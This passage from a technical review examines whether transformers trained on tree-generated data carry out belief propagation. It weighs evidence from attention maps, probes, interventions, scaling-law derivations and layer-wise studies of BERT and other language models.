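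So a network could run inside-outside with maps that look nothing like nested blocks, and it could have level-by-level attention without running belief propagation.

### Two levels in one layer

The number of layers doesn't establish whether the attention maps can be read as an inference algorithm either, since three layers did nearly as well as four in root classification. Garnier-Brun and colleagues point out that a transformer layer contains several operations, so it's hard to say how many steps of an algorithm one layer can perform.

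Two layers could be enough for a tree with four levels. Suppose that one position in each block of four leaves attends to those leaves with weights in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. Each subset of these weights has a different sum, so the total weight on each symbol determines which leaves carry it. A block has only 4⁴ = 256 possible contents, so a feed-forward network with 2,048 hidden units can look up the grandparent for each. The second layer then does the same with the four grandparents to find the root. A one-layer network can't do this for the whole sequence at once because there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences.

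A network of this kind has to learn 256 cases, while one that works level by level has to learn 16 pairs. This may be why the shallower networks needed more data. The attention blocks in this kind of network would still grow from the first layer to the second, though, so we can't conclude from growing blocks that each layer handles one level.

Masked prediction would be a harder test than root classification of how many layers are needed, because all the evidence has to reach the masked position.

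### The same maps without messages

In the hand-built network, attention depends only on position, so the map for any single sequence should look like the average. The published averages can't show whether this is also true of the trained networks, but measuring how much each attention weight varies across sequences would.

Even a perfect match would not show what the network does with the information it collects. For example, the maps for k = 0 and k = 1 look alike, although BP_0 and BP_1 give different answers.

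In the masked task, a network could also rely partly on a lookup table. When only one leaf is masked and the data are unfiltered, every neighbouring subtree used to predict the masked leaf is fully visible, so the symbol at the top of each is certain. In a tree with 16 leaves, the prediction therefore depends on four definite symbols, which can form 4⁴ = 256 combinations. A network could find these symbols by replacing pairs with their parents, then look up the answer in a stored list of 256 entries for each masked position.

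Such a network would give exactly the same probabilities as belief propagation and could have the same attention maps. But it would pass only definite symbols, not probabilities, from level to level. The test on random sequences can't rule it out, because those sequences also have just one masked leaf and every pair in them has a parent.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about how much attention weights explain. That year, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) cites it and a 2019 paper by Serrano and Smith as practical evidence that models rarely need one specific attention pattern to perform well. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention, also in 2019. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues,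 2023) cites them for the view that such findings don't completely invalidate existing methods.

These positions are compatible. A network may depend on the attention pattern it has learned even if many other patterns could solve the task. But the pattern's fit with an algorithm is weaker evidence that the network uses that algorithm if many other patterns would have worked as well.

Wen and colleagues showed that many different attention patterns can solve the same task, using sequences of nested brackets such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a network has to know which of the brackets still open was opened last. The obvious solution is to attend to that bracket. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer records the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if the contributions of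 each matched pair cancel out in the second layer, and that many attention patterns produce this cancellation.

Uniform attention is one of them. In the sequence "( [ ] {", for example, each opening bracket could contribute a vector for its type and depth, and each closing bracket could contribute minus the vector of its partner. The square brackets then cancel, leaving a round bracket at depth 1 and a curly one at depth 2, so the next closing bracket must be curly. The attention map shows no trace of the nesting because the values and the feed-forward network track it instead. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

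Attention maps also varied widely among networks free to learn their own attention. Wen and colleagues trained such networks from 40 random starting points on sequences with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their maps didn't match the obvious solution. To compare two maps, they summed the squared differences between the maps' cells. This sum averaged 2.2 to 2.3 on one test sequence, not far below the 2.85 for random maps. When they fixed the first layer so that it passed on only bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

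Uniform attention could also solve root classification on a 16-leaf tree. The first feed-forward network would label each symbol with its position, and uniform attention in the second layer would then bring all 16 labelled symbols to every position. Lookups there could identify the four grandparents (4 × 256 = 1,024 cases), and a lookup in the next layer could identify the root. A network could therefore solve the task without developing nested blocks.

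The blocks in the trained networks are still informative, because their sizes followed the range of the correlations in the data. Training the same network from many starting points and measuring the variation as Wen and colleagues did would show how consistently gradient descent produces these blocks.

### Deriving the attention weights in advance

A theory that predicts the numerical values of attention weights is more convincing than one that predicts only their general shape. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives such a theory for one-layer transformers. The data come from a chain of hidden states, not a tree. There are three states and three tokens, and each state favours a different token. At each step, the chain moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise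 stays in the same state.

An exact predictor would update its beliefs about the hidden state one token at a time. Attention handles all the tokens at once, so each earlier token has to make its own contribution without taking the others into account. Piotrowski and colleagues wrote down what the belief becomes under this constraint:

belief = π + Σ_s [P(current state | token s) − π],

where π is the belief before seeing any tokens. In this model, the influence of a token n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)^n. With x = 0.15, it shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step.

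The attention weights of the trained networks followed this decay and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens also pointed in the predicted directions, towards the corners of a triangle. The match was good when each state was moderately more likely to emit its own token than the others, and worse outside that range.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would be unable to do the calculation when the factor 1 − 3x is negative, because attention weights can't be negative. If x is 0.4, for example, the factor is −0.2. The state then stays the same with probability 0.2 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.4, so a token that is evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. Networks with one head did perform worse. In networks with two heads, one head supplied the positive contributions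 and the other the negative ones.

But the sum that attention computes isn't the exact belief. The feed-forward network reshapes it, a step that Piotrowski and colleagues describe but don't derive. After this step, the network's vectors closely match the exact beliefs. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already found this match in trained transformers. The attention alone therefore shows the network adding up independent corrections, but not the reshaping that follows.

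The hand-built network for trees makes equally precise predictions. In layer 3, for example, leaf 1 should give a weight of 1/4 to each of leaves 5 to 8 and receive the same message from all four. Researchers could check these predictions in the trained networks in the same way.

### Experiments that change the attention

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a pattern is to alter the pattern and see whether the predictions change. Garnier-Brun and colleagues report no such interventions on their networks, and Parley reports none on trees of varying shape, so the closest experiments are those on sequences of brackets.

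Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on at least 20 types of bracket. In the second layer, a closing bracket gave about 98% or more of its attention to the opening bracket it had to match. When the researchers blocked this one link, accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart dropped by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random link.

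They also used activation patching, which copies hidden states from a normal run of the network into a run with a corrupted input. Copying the state at the closing bracket from just after the second attention layer restored the right answer every time, while copying it from just before that layer didn't restore it at all. The network must therefore have retrieved the matching bracket in that layer.

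By contrast, removing the directions that probes used to read the nesting depth had almost no effect on accuracy. Further experiments suggested that these directions help determine where the second layer attends. So the attention map was a better guide to the mechanism here than the probes. This may not hold for trees. Sharma and colleagues note that their task depends on finding a single token, which favours sharply focused attention, while predicting a masked leaf requires evidence from the whole sequence.

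Li and colleagues found a more complicated relationship. They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket sequences. A network could fit the training data either by checking whether the brackets were properly nested or by only comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. They then identified which rule each network had learned by testing it on sequences such as "))((()", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order.

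In some networks, at least one attention head separated the positions that violated the nesting rule from the others. These networks were more likely to follow the rule on new sequences, so the maps predicted behaviour. The researchers then made all attention uniform. Networks with heads that always gave more attention to violations became worse at applying the rule, as expected. But networks with a more common type of head, which gives more attention to violations only if the last token is itself a violation, became better at it. The presence of these heads was therefore a sign that a network had learned the rule, even though they interfered with applying it.

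Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar data. They therefore consider an ablation with no effect to be weak evidence against a mechanism. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, also finds that attention heads are highly redundant and that a plausible pattern doesn't guarantee causal importance.

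*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a direction found by a probe, but passes the altered states to the output layer without rerunning the layers in between, so the experiment can't show whether those layers use the information. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), strong evidence for a mechanism shows that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and a simpler replacement preserves it, and that all three results hold on new examples.

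### Outputs, quantities and steps

The statement that a transformer "implements belief propagation" can mean three things, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence from the Bocconi networks |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Exact probabilities on new and unusual sequences | Strong, with one masked leaf at a time |
| Same intermediate quantities | Messages and tables that can be read where the construction puts them | Partial: ancestors become readable in the right order |
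| Same causal steps | Changing a message changes the answer as the algorithm predicts | Not tested |

The evidence on intermediate quantities is only partial because the probes tested for ancestors, which any method that works up the tree has to find. The stored table sets the hand-built network apart from other such methods. A probe could test for this table by trying to predict its entries from the hidden state at the masked position.

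Results from another network suggest that the table isn't the only solution. Cagnetta and Acevedo's transformer made almost perfect predictions on a tree with five levels and 32 symbols per level. Storing the table and the other quantities would take 32² + 2 × 32 + 5 = 1,093 numbers, but the transformer's vectors have only 768, so it would have to compress them or do something else. The researchers found that the position before the last token held several of the symbols next to that token's branch, which is consistent with a network that collects these symbols first and computes the probabilities at the end.

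### Mixing two runs of a network

An intervention can distinguish belief propagation from another method only if the two methods respond to it differently. The experiment therefore has to create a combination of hidden states that no input would produce. If it only replaced an entire block of leaves with another, every accurate network should give the correct answer for the new sequence, whichever method it used.

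As a simple example, we can run a two-layer network on two sequences from the two-symbol grammar. In both, leaf 1 is masked and leaf 2 is 1, but leaves 3 and 4 are (1, 1) in the first sequence and (2, 2) in the second. Only symbol 1 can produce either pair, so the parent of leaves 3 and 4 is 1 in both sequences, and the correct probability that leaf 1 is 1 is 0.80 in both. We then copy the hidden state at position 3 after layer 1 from the second run into the first, leaving position 4 unchanged.

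If position 3 passes on its parent's symbol, the answer should not change, because the parent is the same in both runs. If it still passes on its own leaf, the network will combine a 2 from leaf 3 with a 1 from leaf 4. Only symbol 2 produces that pair, so the answer should move to 0.86. The experiment distinguishes a network that works up the tree from one that gathers all the leaves before doing the calculation in one place. A probe can't distinguish them, because a position may hold both its leaf and its parent while later layers use only one.

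Blocking an attention link would test whether the evidence takes the expected route. If leaf 1 can't read from positions 3 and 4 in layer 2, belief propagation predicts an answer of 0.82, the same as if both leaves were masked. An answer that stays at 0.80 would mean that the information arrived another way. In a larger tree, leaf 1 should read from leaves 5 to 8 in layer 3. Replacing those leaves' hidden states with those of a block with a different grandparent should therefore change the answer if done after layer 2, but not if done after layer 3.

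These experiments would still not distinguish belief propagation from a network that passes on definite symbols and looks up the answer, because that requires a message that is uncertain. Suppose leaves 1 and 3 are masked and leaves 2 and 4 both carry the symbol 2. The evidence from leaf 4 then favours 2 over 1 as the right-hand parent by three to one. Belief propagation weighs both possibilities and gives a probability of 0.54 that leaf 1 is 1, whereas a network that uses only the more likely parent gives 0.50.

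The Bocconi networks were trained with only one masked leaf at a time, so they might fail this test because their training never included two. In that case, they would have learned a method that works for single masks but isn't belief propagation in general. To test whether training can produce the general algorithm, researchers would need to train networks with several masked leaves and then repeat the interventions.

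## Evidence from models trained on natural language

Real text doesn't come with exact probabilities or hidden symbols to compare a network with, so researchers study training by measuring how many tokens a model combines, or how far back its predictions and the text it generates depend on earlier tokens. To study layers, they compare hidden states with the sentence structure that a parser finds, or track how long the content of the hidden states lasts as the text goes on.

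### How many tokens, and how far apart

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, used simplified copies of real text to study the order of learning. They first built transformers that can combine only a limited number of tokens. Attention in these networks depends on position alone, and the only nonlinear operation is squaring. Without squaring, a layer can only add up separate contributions from the tokens. The first squaring produces products of two contributions, and each further squaring doubles the maximum number in a product. A network with ℓ such layers can therefore capture interactions among at most 2^ℓ + 1 tokens, including the token to be predicted. The limits for one, three and five layers are 3, 9 and 33 tokens.

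The researchers trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and used each network to generate a "clone" of the collection. Each clone reproduces interactions only up to its network's limit on the number of tokens involved. They tested an ordinary BERT-style model on the clones while it learned from the original stories. Its error on the simplest clone levelled off first, while the model was still learning interactions among more tokens. The researchers found the same order with a GPT-style model and with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

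Like the filtered data in the Bocconi experiments, the clones keep the simpler structure and remove the rest. But filtering removes structure above a certain height in the tree, while a clone removes interactions among more than a certain number of tokens, however far apart they are. For example, an opening quotation mark makes a closing one more likely 30 tokens later, but this interaction involves only two tokens. Predicting leaf 16 of a tree from the parent of leaves 13 and 14 involves three tokens, even though they are all in the same block of four, because the parent depends on the combination of its children.

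The restricted networks can attend to any position, so even the three-token clone can contain correlations over long distances. Rende and colleagues therefore showed that language models learn to combine a few tokens before they learn to combine many, but not that they learn short distances before long ones. In tree-generated data the two orders usually coincide, since a network that uses a larger block also has to combine more tokens.

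*Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study training and not only finished models, places this result in a line of research on networks that learn simple statistics first. It cites Belrose and colleagues (2024), who tested networks on data that matched only the simpler statistics of the training set. The networks' loss on this data fell and then rose, much as the Bocconi networks' accuracy on filtered data rose and then fell. *Position* also cites Chang and Bergen (2025), who found that early in training, language models develop a part that predicts each token from the previous one.

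The paper raises an alternative explanation. Networks may learn frequent patterns first, and the frequent patterns in natural data may happen to be the ones that simple statistics can describe. This would fit the experiments that separated distance from correlation strength, because more frequent patterns also produce stronger correlations over the whole dataset.

### Longer correlations in generated text

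*The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Alessandro Favero's doctoral thesis, comes closer to measuring distance. Favero and colleagues trained MD4, a diffusion language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens. The model had 12 layers and about 165 million parameters, and they trained it for one pass over the roughly 10¹⁰ tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At several points in training, they had the model generate about a million tokens and measured the correlation between tokens at each distance.

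Until the model had trained on about 7 × 10⁷ tokens, or 0.7% of the total, the correlations in its text were no larger than sampling noise at any distance, so its words were almost independent of each other. After that, correlations appeared and extended to longer and longer distances. At 10⁸ tokens, the model wrote strings such as "swim a cycle who retains highly weapons batch floor". At 10⁹ tokens, it combined words correctly over short stretches but did not form coherent sentences, and by 10¹⁰ tokens most of its sentences were coherent. A second measure, based on how well contexts of different lengths predict the text, showed the same trend.

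Sequences generated by diffusion models trained on the Random Hierarchy Model also developed short-range correlations first. With text, though, the measurement covers only pairs of tokens, so a correlation at a distance of 50 may come from a shared topic as easily as from a sentence structure that spans 50 tokens.

Each new batch contained new text, so the amount of data and the number of training steps grew together, but we can still tell which mattered in the first phase. The researchers measured correlations on 2¹⁹ pairs of tokens, so they could not distinguish values of S (the sum of squared correlations used earlier) below 1/2¹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, from noise. A learner that counted pairs in 7 × 10⁷ training tokens could detect values down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, more than a hundred times smaller. The short-range correlations that appeared later were therefore already detectable in the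 data when the model was still writing unrelated words. The delay at the start probably reflects how quickly training changes the weights, which the signal-to-noise argument does not cover.

### Predicting the scaling law from the text

A language model's loss usually falls as a power of the amount of text it is trained on. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent from two properties of the text, without assuming any grammar.

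One property is how fast correlations weaken with distance. If the correlation between tokens n places apart is proportional to n^(−β) and the sampling noise to 1/√P, where P is now the number of training tokens, the largest distance at which a correlation is still detectable grows as

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Suppose the best possible loss with n tokens of context exceeds its final value by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). If the model uses everything within the distance n* well and nothing beyond it, its excess loss is proportional to

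(n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The researchers obtained β by counting pairs of tokens in TinyStories and WikiText. To obtain γ, they used the loss of well-trained models after n tokens of context as an estimate of the best possible loss, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. GPT-2-style transformers, LLaMA-style transformers and Mamba, which is not a transformer, gave consistent values, so γ appears to be a property of the text and not of a particular model.

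| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, decay of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, benefit of context | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data needed to double the usable distance | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |
| Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in data | 65% | 72% |

The last two rows follow from the exponents. To test the prediction, the researchers trained a separate model from scratch for each amount of data, so the effect comes from the data, not from longer training. The measured losses fell at close to the predicted rate on both datasets. The researchers also fitted exponents directly to the measured curves, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped the predicted range for all eight points on WikiText and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories.

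To test the order of learning in more detail, they also plotted the loss after n tokens of context against the amount of training data, for each context length n. The curves for longer contexts keep falling long after those for short contexts have flattened out. According to the theory, the curves should coincide if we divide the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiply the loss by n^γ. They very nearly did on both datasets, and the match became visibly worse when the researchers used values of β outside the measured range. The LLaMA-style model on TinyStories was an exception, and its curves matched best at a β of 0.6 to 0.7.

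The theory also requires a model to learn quickly to use the tokens within reach, so that distance is the main limit on its performance. This held for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Once the corresponding correlations were clearly detectable, the loss for these contexts approached its final value faster than the overall loss fell.

The same formula works for the Random Hierarchy Model. With v = 32 and m = 8, doubling the distance divides the correlation by 8, so β = 3, and learning one more level divides the excess loss by about 4, so γ = 2. The predicted exponent is 2/6 = 1/3, so the excess falls to a quarter with every 64-fold increase in data, which is the rate given earlier for transformers. In English, doubling the usable distance takes less than four times as much data, instead of 64 times, but each doubling also brings a much smaller improvement.

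This is the strongest evidence that the signal-to-noise argument applies to natural language, but it covers only short distances. Even with the largest datasets in the study, only a few tens of tokens of context were usable, roughly a few sentences. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the researchers used only the part of the curve before that change. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for current language models, which train on trillions of tokens and have contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

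The agreement also doesn't show that the models reconstruct a tree. Lin and Tegmark showed that trees produce correlations that decay as a power of distance, but the derivation applies to any text with such a decay, whether or not a tree produced it. The curves for text are smooth, whereas those for the Random Hierarchy Model fall in steps. We would expect smooth curves if phrases vary in length, because a given distance would then correspond to different heights in the tree in different sentences.

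### From phrases to clauses in BERT

Well before the experiments on synthetic trees, Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) that BERT's layers follow the order of traditional language-processing software. Information about parts of speech came first, followed by syntax, then the roles of the participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing.

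They summarised each type of information by its expected layer. If S(ℓ) is the accuracy of a probe that can use all layers up to ℓ, the expected layer is

Σ_ℓ ℓ × [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / Σ_ℓ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)],

the average layer weighted by how much each one improves the probe. If accuracy rises by 6 points at layer 1, 3 points at layer 2 and 1 point at layer 3, the expected layer is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 10 = 1.5. Information can therefore have a low expected layer and still become clearer in later ones.

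Parts of speech and coreference are different kinds of information rather than different levels of one tree, but *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the same measure to parts of a single syntax tree. It uses dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on and have no hidden symbols. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links from "a" and "major" to "stir" belong to a small phrase, while the links from "concert" and "stir" to "caused" form the structure of the whole clause.

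The researchers took 50,000 single-clause sentences from WikiText-103 and used a standard parser to produce their trees. They trained a probe that maps the hidden states to points whose distances match the number of links between words in the tree, and rebuilt each tree from these distances. In both the 12-layer and the 24-layer version of BERT, the clause structure had a higher expected layer than the small phrases for all four sentence types they studied. The results did not fit either of the alternatives they had considered, that BERT builds the clause first or that it builds everything at once.

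This result is the closest parallel in real text to the probes on synthetic trees, where a leaf's parent became readable before its grandparent. But the links within a phrase also tend to be shorter, so the order could reflect distance in the sentence as well as height in the tree. The result compares only two heights, and an expected layer is an average, so it doesn't imply that BERT processes one level per layer.

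The researchers also examined whether the layer at which clause structure emerged was related to BERT's performance. They gave it pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids", and checked which one it found more probable. The layer differed between successes and failures, even when the final tree was correct, and the researchers suggest that there is an optimal point for building the structure. The smaller BERT was right in 984 of 1,000 cases, so for that model the comparison depends on 16 failures.

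Later research has supported a looser version of the 2019 order. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of syntax in language models, finds that probes most often locate syntactic information in the middle layers. The studies it covers usually describe syntax as stronger in these layers than in others, but not confined to them. The review favours a gradual, overlapping change from layer to layer over a strict pipeline. It also notes that studies disagree about where the middle layers end and the upper ones begin.

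Researchers disagree about how well established it is that language models process syntax before meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that they do, which its own geometric measurements "partially confirm". According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), this kind of research has largely lapsed because earlier methods could not separate the different types of information, and few studies have extended it beyond BERT.

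### Features that last longer in deeper layers

Cagnetta and Acevedo apply the autocorrelation measure from their synthetic experiments to language models. It compares a layer's hidden states at two positions a given distance apart, so it does not require a parsing program.

They measured the autocorrelation in Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, using WikiText and The Pile, a large and varied collection of English text. In the earliest layers, the autocorrelation disappeared within a few tokens. At any given distance, it was larger in deeper layers, although this pattern was less regular in Pythia.

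To find out what lasts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. The researchers defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens it stays active each time it switches on, and examined the 1,000 most active features in each layer.

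In the first layer, nearly all features were active for a single token at a time. Features stayed active for longer in deeper layers, with most of the increase in the first half of each network and a levelling off or slight fall in the last quarter. The typical change was small. In Gemma 2 2B on The Pile, the average duration rose from 1.1 to 1.8 tokens, though some features in deeper layers lasted for tens of tokens.

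#### Frequency and order

A feature that is active more often will have longer runs by chance. If a feature is active on a fraction f of the tokens, independently each time, its runs last 1/(1 − f) tokens on average, or 1.05 tokens for f = 0.05. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested whether this explains the growth by shuffling the positions within each text, which keeps the frequency of every feature but destroys the order. In Gemma 2 2B, persistence after shuffling stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 in all layers, so frequency can't explain most of the growth.

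After shuffling, the autocorrelation was the same at every distance instead of decaying, and its level was higher in deeper layers. This constant part comes from the average hidden state of each text. The tokens of a recipe, for instance, may all share something that the tokens of a court ruling lack. This constant part makes the autocorrelation of the deepest layers look very long-range, although it contains no information about position in the text.

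When the researchers subtracted each text's average, the total autocorrelation still grew through the first half of the network but then levelled off, or fell slightly in the case of Gemma 2 9B. So the range of correlations that depend on position increases with depth only up to about the middle of these models. This fits other measurements that Cagnetta and Acevedo cite, in which abstract content peaks or levels off in the middle layers.

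It also fits the synthetic results better than steady growth would. In their own five-layer network, the autocorrelation at distances of one to seven tokens was two to four times smaller in layer 4 than in layer 3. Parley also compares the two halves of the networks trained on varying trees to language models, in which earlier research found that later layers gradually refine the output.

#### Persistence and autocorrelation

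Layers whose features were more persistent also had a larger total autocorrelation. The correlation between persistence and total autocorrelation across a model's layers ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model, the text and whether the researchers used the mean or the median persistence. After they subtracted each text's average, the correlation rose in 14 of the 20 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in the four that involved Gemma 2 9B. These correlations are modest evidence by themselves, because any two quantities that grow through the first half of a network will be correlated across its layers.

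The researchers therefore took stretches of text on which a persistent feature was active, removed that feature's direction from the hidden states at all positions except the last, and measured how much the similarity to the last position decreased. As a control, they removed a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist. The table shows the decrease as a percentage, with the range across the two text collections.

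| Model | One persistent feature | Same feature, compared with the token after the stretch | All active features | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12.2 to 13.3 | 8.1 to 8.4 | 43.7 to 60.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2 to 3.9 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 58.8 to 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0 to 3.2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 53.0 to 53.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2 to 4.4 | 1.8 to 2.1 | 64.3 to 68.1 | 0.0 to 0.1 |
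| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 to 7.3 | 3.8 to 4.2 | 65.8 to 67.6 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

A single persistent feature accounts for a small but clear share of the similarity, while the control accounts for almost none. Part of this difference arises because the persistent features are larger. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, they typically made up 1.2% of the squared length of the hidden state, compared with 0.29% for the control features, but this fourfold difference is too small to fully explain the contrast in the table. The effect was weaker just after the feature switched off, as expected, but in Pythia about two thirds of it remained. Evidently, a feature can still be present in the hidden state when the autoencoder counts it as inactive.

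Removing all active features left at least a third of the similarity in place. One reason is that, at some layers, the autoencoders' reconstructions miss up to 30% of the squared length of the hidden states.

The experiment shows what the autocorrelation consists of, but not whether the model uses it. The researchers changed the hidden states and recalculated their similarity. They did not run the rest of the network on the changed states to see whether its predictions worsened.

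Cagnetta and Acevedo cite studies in which slowly changing features tended to represent meaning, while quickly changing ones represented words and syntax. Persistent features therefore don't necessarily correspond to levels of a syntax tree. A feature that stays active for 30 tokens may represent a paragraph's topic rather than a long phrase.

A 2023 study by Skrill and Norman-Haignere measured range more directly by altering individual tokens and recording how far away the hidden states changed. In early layers, a token's influence fell off exponentially with distance. In deeper layers, it reached further and fell off as a power law. Lin and Tegmark found the same contrast between correlations in Markov chains, which decay exponentially, and those in tree-structured sources, which decay as a power law. The deeper layers' response to distant tokens therefore suits hierarchical data. The experiment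 measures a layer's range but doesn't identify which words the layer groups together.

### Attention maps on real sentences

None of these studies recovers a level-by-level tree computation from the attention maps of a large language model. The closest evidence from attention concerns individual grammatical relations. *Derivational Probing* cites two 2019 studies that found that some attention heads tend to link words connected in the dependency tree. A head that links verbs to their objects shows that the model uses that relation, but not that it combines small phrases in one layer and larger ones in the next.

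The models that showed widening, tree-like attention in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* were tracking the effect of a list of actions, not parsing sentences. The published maps show only three examples. For each pair of positions, the researchers took the highest weight in any head, then kept the strongest links and drew only those that lead to the final position. This selection can reveal a tree among many other connections, but it doesn't show how much attention goes elsewhere.

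Averaging the maps over many sequences worked for the Bocconi networks but would fail on English. Words 3 and 4 may form a phrase in one sentence and belong to different phrases in the next, so averaging would blur any blocks. The smaller BERT also has 144 attention heads, compared with four in the Bocconi networks, and different heads in the same layer could handle phrases of different lengths.

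Researchers could instead use a parsing program to find the phrases in each sentence, and then measure how much of each layer's attention goes to the neighbouring phrase at each height of the tree. If a model builds the tree from smaller phrases to larger ones, attention to the neighbouring phrase should peak in later layers for larger phrases. Researchers would also need to block this attention and check that the predictions change, as in the experiments on brackets. Parley notes that researchers have identified some syntax circuits in language models, but that finding and interpreting such circuits more generally is still difficult and often depends on human judgment.
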